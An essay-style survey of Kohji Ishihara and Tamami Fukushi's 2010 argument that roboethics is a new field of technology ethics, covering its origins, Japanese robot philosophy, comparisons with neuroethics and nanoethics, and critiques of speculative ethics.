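# Kohji Ishihara and Tamami Fukushi on roboethics as a new field in the ethics of technology

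## Robot ethics before 2010, and the two authors

Roboethics is applied ethics for the people who design, build and use robots. In 2010 the philosopher Kohji Ishihara and the neuroethics researcher Tamami Fukushi edited a special issue on the subject for the journal *Accountability in Research*. In their introduction (volume 17, number 6, pages 273 to 277) they claimed that roboethics had become a new field of the ethics of technology, the branch of applied ethics concerned with making and using technology. They compared it with neuroethics and nanoethics, two other young fields. They reasoned that robotics was growing as fast as brain science and nanotechnology, and that robots now posed real problems as well as fictional ones.

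### How roboethics began

The word "roboethics" was eight years old when Ishihara and Fukushi wrote about the field. It comes from Gianmarco Veruggio, an Italian engineer who led underwater robot campaigns in Antarctica and the Arctic and ran live science sessions with Italian schools during them. In 2000 he founded an association, Scuola di Robotica, to explain robotics to young people and the public. According to *The Pransky interview*, this teaching led him to coin the word in 2002.

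The word "roboethics" was officially introduced in January 2004 at the First International Symposium on Roboethics in Sanremo, Italy, which Scuola di Robotica organised with a robotics laboratory in Pisa and a theological institute in Rome. In an interview for the Austrian Ministry of Defence's *Ethical and legal aspects of unmanned systems* (2010), Veruggio recalled two days of talks, in the villa where Alfred Nobel spent his last years, about a word that no encyclopedia had listed. Not all the roboticists accepted that their work raised ethical questions. Veruggio (2005) reported in *The Birth of Roboethics* that the anthropologist Daniela Cerqui identified three groups among the participants: those who thought their work strictly technical and free of moral responsibility, those who asked whether robots would respect present social conventions, and those who worried about long-term matters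 such as the gap between rich and poor countries.

The Robotics and Automation Society of the IEEE, the world's largest association of engineers, set up a technical committee on roboethics in the same year, with Paolo Dario, Ron Arkin and Kazuo Tanie as members. The committee held a workshop in Barcelona in April 2005. IRI's *Outreach initiative*, a page from a robotics institute in Barcelona, reproduces the committee's founding declaration, which begins with the unintended use of robotics research in war. According to the society's page, IEEE-RAS's *Robot Ethics*, military robots dominated the early discussion, and social robots, which are meant to live or work among people and interact with them, became prominent only later.

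In 2005 the European Robotics Research Network (EURON) funded a "Roboethics Atelier", a workshop of roboticists and humanities scholars that produced the Roboethics Roadmap in 2006. According to Veruggio and Operto (2006), in *Roboethics*, the Roadmap's contributors looked about ten years ahead and left out robot consciousness, free will and robot rights as premature. They also declined to issue a declaration of principles, since nobody had authorised them to. Instead, they listed issues for further study: military robots, terrorism, implants that enhance the body, and who is responsible when a robot causes harm.

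Roboethics remained a topic at robotics conferences after 2006. The Japanese paper *ロボット開発をめぐる二つの倫理学* ("Two ethics of robot development") records yearly workshops at the IEEE's main robotics conference and a charter on intelligent robots from Chiba University. This is evidence that roboethics existed as an activity by 2010, but weaker evidence that it was a field with its own questions, because so much of it depended on a small group of people. Veruggio chaired both the symposium and the Atelier, and the idea of an IEEE committee came out of Sanremo, as he noted in *Roboethics* (2010).

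### Neighbouring fields

Neuroethics is the study of ethical questions that arise from brain science and its applications. For example, if a healthy volunteer's brain scan in a psychology experiment shows what may be a tumour, what does the researcher, who is not the volunteer's doctor, owe the volunteer? Nanoethics covers the corresponding questions about technology that works at the scale of molecules, such as whether a researcher's responsibility extends beyond the laboratory. McGinn asked nanotechnology researchers this question, and most answered that their responsibility extends to the society that will use their results, according to *Ethics and Occupational Health in the Contemporary World of Work*. A group devoted to nanoethics formed at California Polytechnic State University in 2003, a year before Sanremo.

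Such fields appeared together in the first years of the century partly because of fear. In March 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* magazine that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. Veruggio wanted roboticists to address the ethics of their work sooner than nuclear physicists and genetic engineers had. Those scientists had done so only after alarming events, when the public in many countries was already demanding bans or strict controls. Funding bodies also pushed researchers to consider ethics early. The European Commission, under its research programme for those years, required every proposal to include a section on the project's ethical issues.

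Older kinds of ethics also seemed not to cover the new cases. In *Ethical considerations of neuroscience research* (2007), Fukushi and her colleagues argued that existing biomedical ethics would have difficulty with incidental findings in brain scans, the use of scans in criminal matters, and drugs or devices that enhance cognition. Anyone who proposes a new field of ethics needs a similar argument, showing that the existing field cannot deal with the problems a new technology causes.

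Roboethics is also distinct from machine ethics, the attempt to build moral rules or moral judgment into machines. If a hospital buys a robot that brings patients their medicine, the staff and the manufacturer have to decide whether a confused patient may be left alone with it overnight, which is a question of roboethics. Machine ethics covers how to program the robot to respond rightly when the patient refuses the medicine. Veruggio and Operto explicitly limited the Roadmap to "the human ethics of the robots' designers, manufacturers and users", and said that nobody could put an artificial ethics into a robot's control system until roboethics had taken root in society. J. Storrs Hall, whom Veruggio quoted as an optimist, took the opposite view, that people have a duty to build machines morally better than themselves if they can.

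Writers have never kept to this distinction consistently. Within a few years of Sanremo, many treated "roboethics", "robot ethics" and "machine ethics" as near synonyms, and the more recent *Ethical governance of AI-based humanoid carebots* places roboethics within machine ethics.

### Japan

Ishihara and Fukushi worked in Japan, which had more industrial robots than any other country. At the end of 2003 it had 348,734 in operation, about 44 per cent of the world total, according to the economy ministry's Robot Policy Study Group (ロボット政策研究会, 2006). Nearly all were in factories. In 2004 Japanese makers shipped industrial robots worth 577 billion yen, while the market for all other robots was about 7 billion. Social robots were therefore a very small business, but two products had done much to raise expectations for them.

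Honda unveiled its humanoid robot P2 in December 1996. P2 stood 182 centimetres tall and weighed 210 kilograms, according to Honda's *History of Robotics Development*, and it carried its computers and batteries on board. It could walk over uneven floors and climb stairs. Thirty years later, the IEEE honoured P2 with a citation, reprinted by Honda (2026), that credited it with a shift from machines for industrial tasks to mobile agents for social and assistive roles. Sony (2002) dates its robot dog, AIBO, to May 1999. On June 1, Sony put 3,000 on sale in Japan over the internet at 250,000 yen each, and they sold out in twenty minutes, according to Kids Web Japan's *Robotic Dog Expresses Joy, Sorrow* (1999).

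The government built a policy on this expectation. In 2004 a panel of the economy ministry published a vision of people and robots living together by 2025. According to Okamoto (2013), in *日本におけるロボット倫理学* ("Robot ethics in Japan"), the fullest survey of the Japanese debate up to that time, the vision's aims were to make up for the shortage of workers in an ageing country, to respond to disasters and keep public order, and to give people a more comfortable life. An industrial strategy of the same year included a forecast that the domestic robot market would grow from 0.5 trillion yen to 6.2 trillion by 2025, more than half of it in daily life. In February 2004, participants at a robot fair in Fukuoka signed a World Robot Declaration, which describes next-generation robots as partners that will help people physically and psychologically. The signatories called for measures to promote public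 acceptance of robots and more or less took the benefits for granted. The meeting at Sanremo to ask about the harms had taken place one month earlier.

Some Europeans concluded that Japanese roboticists had no views on ethics. Naho Kitano, who quoted one such complaint in 2005, replied that Japan had a different history with machines, not a defect. Okamoto's survey partly supports Kitano, since it shows that Japanese philosophers had been writing about robots for more than thirty years, although they most often asked whether a robot could have a mind.

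Natsuhiko Yoshida published *The Philosophy of Robots* in 1971, as industrial robots were spreading through Japanese factories. Yoshida thought that factories without workers might one day lead to the society served by robots that novelists had imagined, and considered three possible consequences. First, a robot that talked and thought like a person might show that the human mind is part of nature like anything else. Religion and beauty might then lose their hold, much as the heavens lost their sacred character when astronomers stopped believing that the sun circles the earth. Second, the end of most labour might divide humanity into a few managers and a great mass under their control. Third, everybody might turn to intellectual work and fight bitterly over who had an idea first. Okamoto judges that some of this fits the present century fairly well and some of it was needless worry. The point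 about the mind is the most interesting one here because it concerns how robots affect people's understanding of themselves, which no safety rule or liability law would address.

Masao Kurosaki came closer to roboethics in Veruggio's sense. In a 1987 book he argued that intelligence arises in dealings with others and is not a property inside a person or a computer. In a second book, in 1998, he discussed whom to blame when a robot does wrong. He warned readers against the novelist Isaac Asimov's "three laws", which are rules for robots to obey. He argued that ethics should instead apply to the people who make and use robots, just as an owner answers for a fierce dog that bites somebody and a driver answers for a car that hits somebody. The Roadmap took the same position eight years later, and both versions have the same weakness, which is that they hold only for a limited time. Kurosaki said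 that nobody could build a responsible robot for some decades, not that one was inconceivable. Veruggio and Operto left the morality of robots aside because it lay beyond the ten years they considered.

In *The Mind of Robots* (2001), Masayoshi Shibata asked how engineers could get a robot to make moral judgments. Shibata answered that the robot would need something like feelings of good and evil, because a moral judgment, unlike a mere calculation, moves a person to act. In 2009, Minao Kukita divided robot ethics into the ethics of making robots, the ethics that robots should follow, and the ethics of how people treat robots. Kukita held that the first hardly differs from existing engineering ethics, and that the questions peculiar to robot ethics lie in the other two.

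If Kukita is right, it is hard to claim that roboethics is new. Roboethics as Veruggio defined it is mostly about makers and users, the part Kukita thought familiar. Veruggio and Operto had conceded that, for those who regard robots as mere machines, roboethics is comparable to applied engineering ethics. Anyone who wanted to call it a new field in 2010 without appealing to robots with minds needed another reason to call it new.

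### Ishihara, Fukushi and the grant

Ishihara had already worked in the ethics of technology, the field that roboethics was supposed to extend. According to the University of Tokyo staff page *Ishihara, Kohji*, Ishihara received a doctorate in philosophy from that university in 1996, was associate professor of ethics at Hokkaido University from April 1997 to March 2008, and became an associate professor at Tokyo in April 2008. At Hokkaido, Ishihara wrote on the ethics of risk analysis and, with Takahiko Nitta and Nobuo Kurata, edited *科学技術倫理を学ぶ人のために*, a textbook on the ethics of science and technology. Ueki (2006) reviewed the textbook and recommended it also to general readers interested in technology and society. Another edited volume, *Progress of Ethics of Technology*, came out in 2009.

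Ishihara also worked in the philosophy of mind. In 2007 he published a paper on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's critique of artificial intelligence and on the synthetic approach, which tries to understand humans or other living things by building artificial versions of them. A roboticist who follows this approach builds a humanoid partly to find out what a human being is. Ishihara had therefore already considered a reason for building robots that an ethicist of technology would not normally have to consider.

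Fukushi had seen at first hand how a new field of ethics starts. *ニューロエシックスの現状* ("The present state of neuroethics") records that the Japan Science and Technology Agency, a government body that funds research, set up a neuroethics group at its institute for science and society, RISTEX, in 2004. Japanese writers had not yet settled on a translation of the word "neuroethics". In a biographical note in *The History and Future Prospects of Neuroethics*, Fukushi (2024) describes starting out at RISTEX as a researcher on a long-term study of child development, and organising Asia's first international symposium on neuroethics in July 2006. In the 2007 paper, she and her colleagues complained that American and European neuroscience societies had responded to the new questions with conferences, study programmes and publications, while Japanese neuroscientists had done little. They also held that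 ethics depends on religion, culture and social background, so Japan could not simply import the results. When the child development study ended, Fukushi moved to science policy at the agency's Center for Research and Development Strategies. The byline of *Involving Interface* (Anderson, Ishiguro and Fukushi, 2010), an article in the special issue, still places her at RISTEX.

The funding came through Ishihara. KAKEN, the public database of Japan's main research grants, lists a philosophy and ethics project that ran from 2009 to 2011 under a Japanese title meaning "Construction of a basic theory of roboethics". It received 4.29 million yen, with 1.56 million in each of the first two years and 1.17 million in the last. Two roboticists took part as co-investigators, Atsuo Takanishi of Waseda University in Tokyo and Jorge Solis, listed at Karlstad University in Sweden. Maika Nakao of the University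 of Tokyo and Bernhard Irrgang of Dresden University of Technology collaborated. KAKEN does not list Fukushi as a member.

The team set out to identify ethical issues specific to robotics research, especially on humanoids, and to examine what the synthetic approach means for philosophy and ethics. The first aim assumes that such issues exist, which is close to what the 2010 introduction had to prove. For this aim, Ishihara consulted roboticists as well as philosophers. According to KAKEN's *2010 Fiscal Year Annual Research Report*, Ishihara interviewed Japanese roboticists that year about how they saw the relation between their work and society, and in November held a workshop with Irrgang in Dresden on German and Japanese attitudes to robots. The special issue with Fukushi was part of the same year's work, and Solis and Takanishi wrote an article for it on the state of robotics research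 and its bearing on roboethics.

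## The 2010 argument that roboethics is a new field

Ishihara and Fukushi argued that roboethics was a new field because of how robots might affect society and people's view of themselves. According to Okamoto's summary of the introduction, they first explained why ethicists had started to write about robots (pp. 273–274), and then argued that some of the questions lay outside the existing ethics of technology (p. 275).

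### Why robots had become a subject for ethics

Ishihara and Fukushi gave two reasons. One was that ethicists of technology had begun to consider new, fast-growing technologies as well as those society had already accepted. When ethicists write about an accepted technology, they can study accidents, complaints and court cases. There are few of these for a technology that is still mostly in the laboratory, so ethicists have to reason from what engineers plan and expect, which invites the objection that they are only speculating.

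The other reason was the growth of robotics, which Ishihara and Fukushi held was comparable in scale to that of neuroscience and nanotechnology. They also held that its ethical problems were starting to occur in practice. Fiction about robots was much older than the research. They recalled Karel Čapek's 1921 play, which introduced the word "robot" and depicted a conflict between human beings and artificial people moulded from a chemical batter. For decades afterwards, discussions of robot ethics were mostly about Čapek and Asimov.

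The claim about growth is sound for robotics research. It is somewhat overstated for commercial social robots, which mattered most for the argument, because their market was so small.

On these two grounds, Ishihara and Fukushi classed roboethics with neuroethics and nanoethics as an ethics of advanced technology. Okamoto's account of their comparison does not include bioethics, which is older and much better established. In *The EURON Roboethics Roadmap*, Veruggio did compare robotics with bioengineering, nuclear physics and computer science, as part of his warning to roboticists not to wait for outside pressure. He was not trying to settle where one branch of ethics ends and another begins.

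Neuroethics and nanoethics were also disputed fields at the time. Roskies (2007), in *Neuroethics beyond genethics*, acknowledged considerable scepticism about whether neuroethics deserved recognition even as a subfield of bioethics. In Japan, Ibuki (2007), in *ニューロエシックスと生命倫理* ("Neuroethics and bioethics"), examined in what sense neuroethics could be an independent discipline and compared its problems with those that bioethicists already handled. Nanoethics was even less established. According to *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* in The New Atlantis, some of the policy analysts, social scientists and freelance futurists interested in nanotechnology were trying to create a new discipline, partly modelled on bioethics. Readers who doubted that either was a real field therefore had no reason to think better of roboethics for resembling them.

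Ishihara gave a more exact account of the resemblance in a 2009 essay on the outlook for the ethics of technology. He named two features that the three fields share. Each deals with an emerging area of research that people expect to have notable real-world applications, and in each, ethicists try to identify and discuss the problems before the public becomes aware of them.

Both features concern timing. They give a funding agency a good reason to pay for ethical work early, before there are products and lobbies to defend them, but not to pay for a separate field, because an ordinary ethicist of technology could start work sooner. The same two features would fit synthetic biology, or almost any technology with a large research budget and few customers. Okamoto also concluded that nothing in the opening pages requires separating robot ethics from the existing ethics of technology. The argument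 for a new field has to come from the next step.

### Two questions outside the existing ethics of technology

Ishihara and Fukushi argued that the development of social robots raises two problems that earlier ethics of technology did not cover. The first is predicting and evaluating how robots will change the structure of society. The second is working out how research on social robots will affect the way human beings understand themselves.

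Okamoto quotes a 1989 definition by Arai and colleagues, in which a social robot lives alongside many people, moves about among people nobody has selected in advance, and follows their orders. The emphasis on social robots matters because, unlike factory robots, which work with trained staff in a place arranged for them, they meet children, visitors and confused patients, who have had no training and may never have agreed to the robots' presence. Part of the difficulty is safety, and in a note Ishihara and Fukushi pointed readers to the roboticist Susumu Tachi, who had connected the "safety intelligence" of such robots with the social system around them. Even a perfectly safe robot, however, could change what people expect from one another.

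The two questions also avoid a difficulty that had troubled Japanese writers on the subject, because neither depends on a robot having a mind, feelings or moral responsibility. People may rearrange their lives around a machine, or revise their opinion of themselves after dealing with it, whether or not it has any of these. Ishihara and Fukushi could therefore call roboethics new in 2010 without making predictions about conscious machines. Kukita had come close to the same point a year earlier. One of the questions he thought peculiar to robot ethics was how people's views of morality and society would change once robots took part in social life.

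### An illustration: a care robot in a nursing home

Suppose a nursing home buys a robot that lifts residents out of bed, reminds them to drink and chats with them in the evening.

Most of the manager's worries in the first year are familiar. The robot may drop somebody, and then the home and the manufacturer will argue over who pays. Its camera records residents undressing, so somebody must decide who may see the pictures and when to delete them. A resident with dementia cannot give proper consent to any of this. If the home charges extra for the robot, poorer residents will go without. Hoists, bedside cameras and expensive drugs have already raised all of these problems for engineers, nurses and lawyers. The robot may make the problems harder, but an ethicist would not need a new field to deal with them.

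Now suppose that most nursing homes in the country buy one. Fewer young people train as nurses because there are fewer jobs. Families visit less often because their mother has company in the evenings. The government starts to budget for care on the assumption that machines will cover the nights, and after ten years going back would be very expensive. Each home made a reasonable purchase, but nobody chose the overall result, and no engineer could have prevented it by designing a better robot. A code of conduct setting out what individual engineers or managers owe to the people affected is of little help here. This is the kind of change in social structure that Ishihara and Fukushi had in mind.

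Ishihara and Fukushi's question about self-understanding can arise in an ordinary family conversation. A care home resident might tell her daughter that the robot understands her better than the staff do. The daughter thinks this is a mistake, but to explain what the robot lacks, she has to say what understanding another person consists of, and she may notice that the tired night nurse did not show much of it either. Although there has been no accident or breach of privacy, the family's idea of care has begun to change, and if many families have the same conversation, it may change for everyone.

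Some problems raise both old and new questions. Suppose the manufacturer gives the robot a face and a voice that lead a confused resident to take it for a living companion. Whether this wrongly deceives a vulnerable person is an old question, and medical ethics has a good deal to offer on it. Asking why the resident's comfort should count for less because it comes from a machine raises a question about self-understanding. The two new questions are therefore further questions about cases that ordinary technology ethics already covers in part.

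### Are these questions peculiar to robots?

Earlier machines changed the structure of society too. The car altered where people live, work and shop, and no single driver or engineer chose that result either. Practitioners of technology assessment had been forecasting such changes for legislators and the public since the 1970s. If the existing ethics of technology left this work out, it did so for technology in general, not only for robots.

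Ishihara and Fukushi's partial answer is that social robots enter society in a way that cars do not. A care robot takes over some of what a daughter did for her mother, while a car changes the distance between them. The difference is real but one of degree, since answering machines and televisions had already taken over small parts of what people once did for each other.

Both kinds of question are also older than 2010, which is awkward for the claim that roboethics is a new field. Yoshida raised them in 1971, when he worried about a divided society and about the human mind. According to Okamoto, he treated life with robots as a problem that could really arise in the near future, which is much what Ishihara and Fukushi said thirty-nine years later. The technology had changed in between. Yoshida knew only machines that took over part of a worker's task, and had to imagine the rest, so the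 robots of 2010 make his questions more pressing.

A more direct challenge to the claim about self-understanding comes from neuroethics, one of the fields with which Ishihara and Fukushi compared their own. Illes and Bird, in *Neuroethics*, wrote that advances in neuroscience increasingly challenge long-held views of the self and of the individual's relationship to society. Their statement covers both of the things that were supposed to take roboethics beyond the existing ethics of technology. Neuroethicists have also used the point about self-understanding to set their field apart. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, understanding our own moral thinking might affect our moral views, and this is one of the things that distinguish neuroethics from traditional bioethics.

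The two sciences still produce the effect in different ways. A neuroscientist reports a finding about the human brain, which most people encounter, if at all, as a claim in a newspaper. A roboticist builds something that behaves like a person in certain respects, and people who encounter it respond before they have formed any opinion about it. Roboticists who follow the synthetic approach even intend the effect on human self-understanding. This seems the best case for saying that robotics raises the question in its own way. It is a narrower claim than the one Ishihara and Fukushi made for social robots in general, and it applies far better to the maker of a research humanoid than to the maker of a robot that lifts patients.

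### A new ethics for every technology?

Other writers had already objected to the habit of founding a new "ethics" whenever a science became prominent. The bioethicists Erik Parens and Josephine Johnston made the case against neuroethics in 2007 and restated it in *Response by Erik Parens & Josephine Johnston* (2008), a reply to their critic Eric Racine. They did not think it unreasonable to speak of neuroethics or nanoethics, but in the reply they named three risks of doing so: reinventing what bioethicists have already worked out, exaggerating what the science can teach us about who we are, and exaggerating what ethicists can tell policy-makers, doctors or the public about what to do.

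Racine had replied that neuroethics was bringing in new ethical perspectives through new colleagues and students. Parens and Johnston agreed that it had attracted clever and productive people, but doubted that these people had new perspectives to contribute, or that a new context was enough to produce a new ethical question. They feared that researchers would waste time and money if they failed to notice how familiar the problems were and how few answers were possible. They added that these risks exist in any area of ethics that deals with new science and technology.

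Roboethics is such an area, and the objection applies to it quite closely. If roboethicists worked on the nursing-home case without reading medical ethics, much of their work would repeat what that field has already done. Ethicists who ask about self-understanding may be tempted to exaggerate what a robot can teach people about themselves, and those who ask about social structure may be tempted to promise forecasts that nobody can deliver. This doesn't prove that the two questions are empty, but Ishihara and Fukushi rested their claim on the questions where exaggeration is easiest.

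Roskies gave the best defence of new fields. She accepted that there were practical reasons to hesitate before declaring one, but held that the overriding reason to declare a new field is that it raises new questions. She then compared neuroethics with the closest existing field, genethics, the ethics of genetics, which was several decades older. The two share many questions: who may obtain information about a person's genome or brain, how others might misuse it, how to share benefits fairly, what to do with mere probabilities about future health, and where to draw the line between illness and normality. Roskies told neuroethicists to learn from the older work on these questions. She defended a separate field only for the questions she considered unique to neuroethics, and allowed that genethics had unique questions of its own.

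Roskies's test is fair, and it reveals a weakness in Ishihara and Fukushi's case. They compared roboethics with neuroethics to show a likeness, but the test requires a difference. The more closely the two resemble each other, the less reason there is to keep them apart. A report from the Hastings Center and the Woodrow Wilson Center drew the natural conclusion for new technologies in general. According to the Center for American Progress, it suggested that a single ethics of emerging technologies might be enough, because the technologies, which shared tools and techniques, were converging, and so were the ethical questions. The features that Ishihara found in all three fields, an emerging technology and early attention to its problems, fit that single field well.

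A different defence gives up the claim to novelty and appeals to expertise. In a reply on Mind Hacks' *against neuroethics* (2011), the editor of the journal *Neuroethics* conceded that specialists in other disciplines could discuss everything neuroethicists discuss, but objected that people who know one subject well often talk about problems that require knowledge of two or three. The editor's example was an excellent neuroscientist who thought his laboratory work qualified him to make claims about free will. The defence suits roboethics well. A philosopher who has never worked with a robot is likely to misjudge what it can do, and Ishihara had brought two roboticists into the project for which he edited the special issue. But the defence justifies a joint research group or a journal, and doesn't settle whether the questions differ in kind from older ones.

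Ishihara was still working on that point when the introduction came out. In the grant report for 2010, which KAKEN publishes, he described the special issue as part of an effort to clarify what is distinctive about roboethics. He later reviewed six topics that Veruggio had listed in 2005 and judged that only two were specific to the field. One was the effect of robots on society, in which he included their effect on how people understand themselves. The other was law, specifically who is responsible when an autonomous robot does harm. Law had not been one of the two questions of 2010.

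## Work on the two questions, 2010 to 2014

The special issue contained research on both questions that Ishihara and Fukushi had set out. Jorge Solis and Atsuo Takanishi surveyed humanoid robots, and a Dutch team studied what people expect of robots in long-term care. Fukushi wrote about human self-understanding with Miranda Anderson of the University of Edinburgh and the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro. Ishihara returned to both questions in a chapter of Funk and Irrgang's *Robotics in Germany and Japan* (2014), a book that grew out of the Dresden workshop of November 2010.

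### What humanoid robots could do

Solis and Takanishi thought that robots were gradually spreading from factories to other work, partly to support an ageing society. In their view, researchers therefore had to study how people behave towards robots and what they think of them. They described roboethics as a way to discuss what robots can and cannot do in relation to human beings.

Their own robots at Waseda University included WF-4RIV, which plays the flute, and WAS-2, which plays the saxophone. In *Japan's Robots*, an interview published by nippon.com, Takanishi explained that a version of the saxophonist controls volume by moving its upper lip up and down and pitch by adjusting its lower lip. Such a robot is a small example of the synthetic approach, because engineers have to work out what a human player's lips do in order to build it. Another robot, WKA-3, was a patient for medical training,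 on which trainees could make mistakes without hurting anybody. Anaesthetists at Tokyo Women's Medical University supplied the medical knowledge for it.

These robots are impressive, but one that plays the saxophone is unlikely to change the structure of society. The survey mainly showed how far humanoids still were from everyday use. Takanishi said in *Japan's Robots* that, half a century after research on humanoids began at Waseda, he didn't think anyone in the world was using a truly humanoid robot.

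### The charge of speculation

If social robots are rare, an ethicist who asks how they will change society has little evidence to work with. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, had already criticised this kind of ethics, mainly in writing on nanotechnology and human enhancement, though he meant the criticism to apply more widely. In his account, an author begins with an "if", a technology that might be possible, and continues with a "then", a moral problem that demands attention now. Readers then forget the "if" and worry about the problem as though the technology were on its way.

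Nordmann accepted that if doctors could stop ageing, people would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounts to murder. He objected to shortening this to the claim that anyone who doubts the research will succeed is already complicit in murder. Another of his examples was the claim that if machines come to act more and more independently, we must change the criminal law to hold them responsible.

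Nordmann held that nobody should take foresight seriously when it depends on credulity. He also argued that ethical concern is scarce, so the concern ethicists give to incredible futures is unavailable for present problems. He did not object to all thinking about the future, and contrasted these cases with the statement that the Netherlands will be under water within a few decades if global warming continues. People who hear this ask questions about the present, namely whether the trend will continue and how to stop it, rather than constructing an ethics for a flooded country.

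Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, put the point more mildly. They accepted speculation as part of ethics, since philosophers have always used thought experiments, but complained that ethicists were neglecting existing technologies. Many had discussed implants that would let others read a person's thoughts, but few had discussed deep-brain stimulation, which helped patients with Parkinson's disease but could alter their moods and even their personalities. Hardly anyone had an incentive to check the claims made for nanotechnology, so Nordmann and Rip asked ethicists to encourage discussion of the quality of such promises.

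Ishihara and Fukushi's question about social structure is open to this charge because answering it requires a prediction. Preparing for an unlikely outcome may be worthwhile if the outcome would be bad enough, as the usual defence holds, but that doesn't show which unlikely outcome to prepare for. Roboethicists also had present problems to work on. Royakkers, Daemen and van Est pointed out in *Overal robots* (2012) that American drones were already searching for and attacking Taliban fighters in Afghanistan.

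Armin Grunwald, a philosopher who works on technology assessment, proposed a compromise. He concluded that speculation has a place in thinking about future technologies as "explorative philosophy", which includes the study of human nature and of knowledge, but never as applied ethics. This would preserve the question about self-understanding but somewhat weaken the 2010 claim, since Ishihara and Fukushi had wanted both questions to belong to the ethics of technology. The dispute has continued within robot ethics. De Pagter (2023), in *Should we Speculate about Robots?*, cites the heavy debates over robot rights as an example.

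### A dialogue about care robots

*Beyond Speculative Robot Ethics* (van der Plas, Smits and Wehrmann, 2010), a paper in the special issue, responded to the call for a less speculative ethics. It used vision assessment, a method for examining and improving the expectations people have of a future technology. Usually an analyst reconstructs people's visions from what they have said and written about the technology. Van der Plas and colleagues used a newer, interactive form, in which the people concerned develop the visions together.

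They designed a dialogue between experts in robot technology and the intended users of robots in long-term care. The two groups discussed their hopes and fears for such robots to arrive at better informed and more discriminating visions. The researchers had not expected designs, but the participants also developed some promising robot concepts together, which incorporated moral guidelines they had jointly written.

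A moral guideline could become part of a design. Suppose an engineer imagines a robot that washes and dresses a resident every morning, but the resident wants to keep washing herself and only needs help with her stockings. If they agree that the robot should do nothing she can still do, the engineer has to build a different machine, probably with smaller arms and software that gives her more time.

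This is a good reply to Nordmann as far as it goes. Nobody can observe care in 2040, but people have expectations now, and these influence what funding bodies pay for. Researchers also have reasons to raise those expectations. Anderson, Ishiguro and Fukushi reported that Tadashi Kobayashi, speaking at a 2008 event that led to their paper, warned that scientists who inflate their results when applying for grants damage public confidence in science. Talking with the robots' intended users is some check on this.

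Asking users is a better check on whether a robot would be useful than on whether it can be built, because users have to rely on experts for the second. Official forecasts at the time were bold. According to Royakkers and colleagues, whose book Smits contributed to, South Korea's information ministry expected every family to own a robot by 2020. Hofstede, Askari and colleagues (2025) still described the adoption of robots that give older people social assistance as relatively low, and suggested that current designs may not meet all of their users' needs. Nordmann's caution and the decision to ask users were therefore both sensible.

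The dialogue dealt less well with social structure. A guideline built into one robot can protect the resident who uses it, but it can't stop a government from cutting night staff once most nursing homes have bought such robots. To address that, the participants would need to discuss the whole care system with the people who pay for it.

### Extended minds and shared accountability

Anderson and colleagues approached robots through the extended mind hypothesis, the idea that a person's thinking takes place partly outside the brain. Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who proposed it in 1998, imagined a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes addresses in a notebook and looks them up when he goes out. They argued that the notebook is part of his mind because it does for him what memory does for other people. Anderson and colleagues also applied the idea to friends and laptops. People notice how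 much they depended on a laptop or a friend to think when the laptop breaks down or the friend is gone. Ishiguro operates Geminoid, an android copy of himself, and experiences it as an extension of his own body.

Critics of the hypothesis reply that a notebook can help a man remember without being part of his mind. Anderson and colleagues could accept this and keep most of their argument about responsibility, which depends only on the weaker claim that people think and act with the help of other people and things.

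Ordinary blame assumes that each person has a self in charge of what they do. Clark replaced this with a "soft self", a coalition of brain, body and tools. When a critic asked how such a self could be responsible for anything, he admitted that he didn't yet have a good answer. Anderson and colleagues looked for one in the work of the cultural theorist Judith Butler, who held that responsibility comes from people's relations with one another and doesn't require a unified self. They also adopted a proposal by Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders to speak of "moral accountability" instead of responsibility, which makes it unnecessary to decide whether a robot has the capacities of a person. Floridi and Sanders thought that people had focused on responsible individuals and so overlooked how often serious moral consequences result from many agents, each acting locally.

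Suppose a hospital robot brings a patient the wrong medicine. A doctor had changed the prescription, a nurse had moved the patient to another bed, and the software matched medicines to beds instead of names. None of these would have done harm alone. An inquiry that followed Floridi and Sanders could include the robot and its software among the causes that somebody must answer for, without calling the robot guilty. It would still have to decide who compensates the patient. If accountability is spread too widely, each share may also be too small to make anyone change what they do.

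Anderson and colleagues also argued that different robots may need different moral codes. Human moral views vary between places and periods, and robots vary in their purposes and surroundings. A companion robot, unlike a deep-sea exploration robot, needs some understanding of emotions. A robot's abilities may also affect which code it needs. Robots in Ishiguro's laboratory receive information from cameras around the room that a person standing there may lack, so a privacy rule that suits a human receptionist may not suit them.

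Their military example is less convincing. They accepted that avoiding harm might be a basic rule for robots in general, but noted that engineers were building robot soldiers designed to kill. The existence of such robots doesn't show that a different code is right for them, and Anderson and colleagues themselves thought their existence partly reflected deficiencies in human moral reasoning.

For simple robots, they asked only that designers and users consider the values they build in, deliberately or not. For more complex robots, they recommended combining fixed rules with learning, along with the ability to distinguish their own point of view from someone else's. They mentioned Leonardo, a robot trained to tell its own beliefs from those of others. Much of this is machine ethics, whereas the 2010 introduction had based its case on how robots affect people and society.

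The paper's discussion of androids bears most directly on human self-understanding. Anderson and colleagues compared androids to mirrors, because people may learn how they themselves work by building a likeness of a living thing. They suggested that the human brain attributes personhood to an android without conscious thought. The observer then expects a capable mind and feels uneasy when the android fails to behave as if it had one. They took neuroscientific tests of this kind as evidence that personhood is an illusory concept. That goes too far, because wrongly attributing personhood to an android does not show that personhood is unreal, just as mistaking a mirage for a lake does not show that lakes are unreal. Still, it is unsettling that one's sense of being with another person can be triggered so easily.

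Towards the end, they considered the fear that robots might one day surpass human abilities, reprogram themselves and lose interest in human welfare. They replied that by then closer contact with technology would probably have improved human moral abilities as well. Nordmann criticised this kind of argument, and van der Plas and colleagues tried to avoid it in a paper in the same issue.

### What Ishihara thought specific to robots

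In his chapter in Funk and Irrgang, Ishihara sorted Veruggio's six problem areas as follows.

| Area | Problem | Specific to robots, in Ishihara's view |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Robots replace human workers | No |
| Effect on society | People become dependent on robots or addicted to them | Yes |
| Healthcare | Bioethical issues in the use of robots for care | No |
| Lack of access | Unfair distribution of the economic benefits | No |
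| Deliberate abuse and terrorism | People use robots as weapons | No |
| Law | Who is legally responsible for what a robot does | Yes |

He did not argue for the division at length, but it is mostly plausible. Long before there were social robots, machines took people's jobs and rich countries got new technology first. Weapons are a harder case, because a weapon that selects its own targets makes the question of legal responsibility especially pressing.

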